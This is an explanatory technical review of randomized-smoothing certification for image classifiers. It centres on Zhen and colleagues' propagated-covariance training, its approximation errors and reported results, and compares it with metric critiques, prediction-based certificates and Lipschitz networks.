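In *Simpler Certified Radius Maximization by Propagating Covariances*, Zhen, Chakraborty and Singh (2021) train without the noisy copies. They start with the image as the mean and σ² as the variance of every pixel value, and propagate the mean and covariance to the logits.

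In Zhen and colleagues' ImageNet network, a full covariance matrix for the first convolution would have about 322 billion distinct entries. They instead keep one 64 × 64 matrix of covariances between the layer's 64 channels and use it at every position in the image. In a purely linear network, these covariances are the same at every position away from the edges, because each position receives the same noise and the same weights.

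The single matrix leaves out covariances between positions. To account for them, Zhen and colleagues use a bound that Hanebeck and colleagues published in 2001. If two quantities have a correlation of at most r, treating them as independent and multiplying their variances by 1 + r never underestimates the variance of a weighted sum. For example, the sum of two quantities with variance 1 and correlation 0.2 has variance 2.4, the same as the sum of two independent quantities with variance 1.2.

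This bound applies to two quantities, but a 3 × 3 kernel combines nine. If all nine values have variance 1 and every pair has a correlation of 0.2, their sum has a variance of 23.4, while the rule gives 10.8. In practice, r is a setting to tune. On Places365, a dataset of scene photographs, the average certified radius was 0.509 with r = 0, 0.597 with r = 0.2 and 0.520 with r = 0.4.

At a ReLU, the method computes the mean with the exact formula and leaves the covariance unchanged. Zhen and colleagues justify this by noting that a ReLU reduces the variance of a Gaussian. That is true for a single neuron, but the variance of a sum of neurons can increase. If Z is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, Z and −Z always add up to zero, but their rectified values add up to |Z|, which has a variance of about 0.36. The covariances are therefore estimates, although Zhen and colleagues call them upper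 bounds.

Leaving the covariance unchanged at every ReLU also means the final covariance depends only on σ, r and the weights, not on the image. Training therefore can't reduce it by making the network flat just around the training images, a loophole in losses based on linearisation. But the method also can't detect that a network is more sensitive to noise around one image than another.

The remaining layers also needed changes, so Zhen and colleagues removed batch normalisation and replaced max-pooling with average pooling. At residual connections, they add the covariance matrices of the two parts as if the parts were independent.

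The training loss uses the mean logit m_c of the highest-scoring class, the mean logit m_r of the runner-up, and the variance V of the difference between the two logits:

computed radius = σ(m_c − m_r)/√V

When the prediction is correct, this is the radius formula applied to the probability that the true class scores higher than the runner-up, which Petersen and colleagues also use in their pairwise loss. The full loss is the cross-entropy of the mean logits plus a penalty when the computed radius is below a target. As with the pairwise loss, the link to the decision boundary is exact in a linear network with exact propagation, where the computed radius equals the distance to the boundary.

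### Why the computed radius is not a certificate

The theorem uses the probability that the true class beats all its rivals at once, which is lower than the probability that it beats the runner-up. Suppose a network has ten classes, every logit has independent noise with variance 0.5, and the true class leads each of its nine rivals by 2 on average. The true class then beats any one rival with probability 0.977, and using that probability with σ = 0.5 gives a radius of 1.0. But it beats all nine with probability 0.875, which gives a certified radius of 0.58. The version of the theorem that also uses the runner-up's probability gives 0.84.

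Errors in the covariance change the computed radius as well. Zhen and colleagues compared their covariances with estimates from 1,000 noisy samples in an 18-layer network on ImageNet:

| Layer | 1 | 5 | 9 | 13 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled | 0.243 | 0.913 | 2.740 | 2.999 | 0.712 |
| Propagated | 0.256 | 1.126 | 4.069 | 5.367 | 1.208 |

The propagated variance is 5% too high at the first layer and 79% too high at layer 13. In a deeper network, it is 5.6 times the sampled variance at layer 33. The ReLU step probably causes much of this error, since a real ReLU cuts the variance of a neuron with mean zero to about a third. If V is 1.7 times its correct value, as at layer 17, the computed radius is 23% too small. Ignoring the other rivals has the opposite effect, but the two errors don't necessarily cancel.

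Zhen and colleagues use the computed radius only in training. For their reported results, they ran the sampling procedure of Cohen and colleagues on the trained networks. Errors in the propagation can therefore make the training less effective, but they can't invalidate the certificates.

### Results

The table shows the average certified radius that Zhen and colleagues report.

| Dataset and noise level | Noise augmentation | MACER | Propagated covariance |
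|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | 0.416 | 0.556 | 0.518 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5 | 0.491 | 0.726 | 0.543 |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.25 | 0.379 | 0.418 | 0.425 |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.5 | 0.494 | 0.553 | 0.560 |
| ImageNet, σ = 1 | 0.345 | 0.517 | 0.519 |
| Places365, σ = 0.5 | 0.484 | 0.533 | 0.597 |

Training with propagated distributions was about five times faster than MACER on CIFAR-10 and about 1.5 times faster on ImageNet. The speedup was smaller on ImageNet because MACER uses only two noisy copies of each image there. Two copies were also enough to train a network almost as robust as the one trained with propagated covariances, so propagating the distribution mainly saved time and improved robustness only slightly.

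The CIFAR-10 comparison probably involves different networks. Zhen and colleagues state that they ran all three methods on an 18-layer network, but their CIFAR-10 figures for the two baselines match those Zhai and colleagues published for a 110-layer network. Some of the large gap at σ = 0.5 may therefore come from the smaller network.

On ImageNet the baselines did run on the smaller network, and all three results are low. With a 50-layer network and σ = 0.5, Zhai and colleagues report 0.720 for noise augmentation and 0.831 for MACER. The larger network did much better with plain noise augmentation than the smaller one did with propagation.

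Raising σ from 0.5 to 1 lowered Zhen and colleagues' average certified radius on ImageNet from 0.560 to 0.519. They attribute the drop mainly to the Gaussian assumption, which becomes less accurate as the noise grows. But both baselines also got worse on the same network, and neither makes that assumption. The network's small size is a more likely cause, since MACER's average radius rose from 0.831 to 1.008 on a 50-layer network with the same increase in σ.

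The average certified radius can be misleading because it rewards progress on easy images far more than on hard ones, as Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) show in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*. Raising p, the probability that a noisy copy of an image is classified correctly, from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about as much radius as raising it from 0 to 0.76. With two equally common classes and σ = 1, a classifier that always gives the same answer has an average radius of 1.9 when certified with 100,000 noise samples per image, while one that is right on 90% of the noisy copies of every image reaches about 1.28.

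Sun and colleagues then exploited this weakness. They trained with noise augmentation, discarded the hard images partway through, and concentrated on the easy ones. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, this gave an average radius of 0.760, slightly above the 0.757 of CAT-RS, the best earlier method they tested. But the smoothed network classified only 59.3% of clean images correctly, compared with 68.7% for noise augmentation alone.

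They recommend comparing the best certified accuracy at each radius, across all noise levels. The table makes this comparison for CIFAR-10. The first three rows come from the tests by Sun and colleagues, and the last from Zhen and colleagues, who used only σ = 0.25 and 0.5 on this dataset.

| Training method | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise augmentation | 66.7% | 50.0% | 34.0% | 23.8% |
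| MACER | 68.3% | 55.9% | 42.1% | 34.0% |
| Sun and colleagues | 69.1% | 59.3% | 48.3% | 38.9% |
| Propagated covariance | 72% | 55% | 37% | 27% |

By this measure, propagation stays 3 to 5 points ahead of noise augmentation at all four radii. It does well at small radii, but at larger radii it falls well behind the methods that sample. The networks and training schedules differ between the two studies, so a gap of a few points is weak evidence.

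### Certifying without noisy copies

Several later methods try to avoid the 100,000 noisy copies in certification as well as in training. *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) trains a second network to predict the result of the vote. For a 110-layer network with σ = 0.5, the predicted radius was too large for 20% of the test images, by 27% on average. Because the predicted radius can be too large, it is not a certificate. *RRISE* also predicts the vote, but uses held-out data to correct the predicted radii and make them valid with high probability. Like others of its kind, this guarantee depends on new images resembling the held-out ones.

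The closest relative of distribution propagation is the method of Lin and colleagues. It works in four steps:

1. Linearise the network at the clean image and compute a Gaussian for the logits, including some uncertainty about the last layer's weights.
2. Convert this Gaussian into a Dirichlet distribution over the class probabilities.
3. Draw 100,000 samples from the Dirichlet distribution and count how often the predicted class has the highest probability.
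4. Put a lower confidence bound on this share into the radius formula.

Lin and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 85.4% at radius 0 and 75.2% at radius 1 on an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network with σ = 0.5. The method took 0.7 seconds per image, compared with 9.8 seconds for sampling noisy images.

These figures can't be certificates for the smoothed classifier. When Lin and colleagues ran noisy copies through an ordinarily trained network, only 8.4% of images were correctly classified and certified at radius 0, and none at radius 1. Noise with σ = 0.5 moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 28 in L2 distance, and the linearisation at the clean image may be inaccurate that far away. The confidence bound accounts only for the randomness of the draws from the Dirichlet distribution. A theorem in the paper bounds the error of step 2 when the logit variances are small, but nothing bounds the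 error of the linearisation.

### Certified training in 2025 and 2026

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names randomized smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the current best approaches for L2 certificates. A Lipschitz network is designed to limit how fast its outputs can change with its input. If a perturbation of length r can change the difference between any two logits by at most Lr, and the top logit leads every other by at least D, the prediction has a certified radius of D/L. Computing this radius takes one forward pass and no sampling.

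Zhen and colleagues also compute a radius by dividing a logit difference by a measure of sensitivity that is the same for every image. However, their covariance is an estimate, while L is a proven limit.

*LipNeXt* (2026) scales Lipschitz networks to over a billion parameters. In a comparison on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, its networks had the best results on every measure except CIFAR-10 at a radius of 108/255 (0.42), where an older Lipschitz network certified 49.0% of images. Smoothing still certifies more images at such radii (59.3% at 0.5 in tests by Sun and colleagues), but its certificates have a small chance of being wrong and need many passes through the network per image.

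More data also helps Lipschitz networks. According to the survey *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), training on artificially generated images has raised certified accuracy by up to 8 points. In one set of CIFAR-10 experiments, each doubling of the training set added about 5%.

Smoothing research still relies on sampled noise. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) trains an additional network to choose a noise level for each image, using certified radii estimated from a few samples. Neither Sun and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues include the propagated-covariance method in their main comparisons, so nobody has tested it against the strongest recent methods on the same network.
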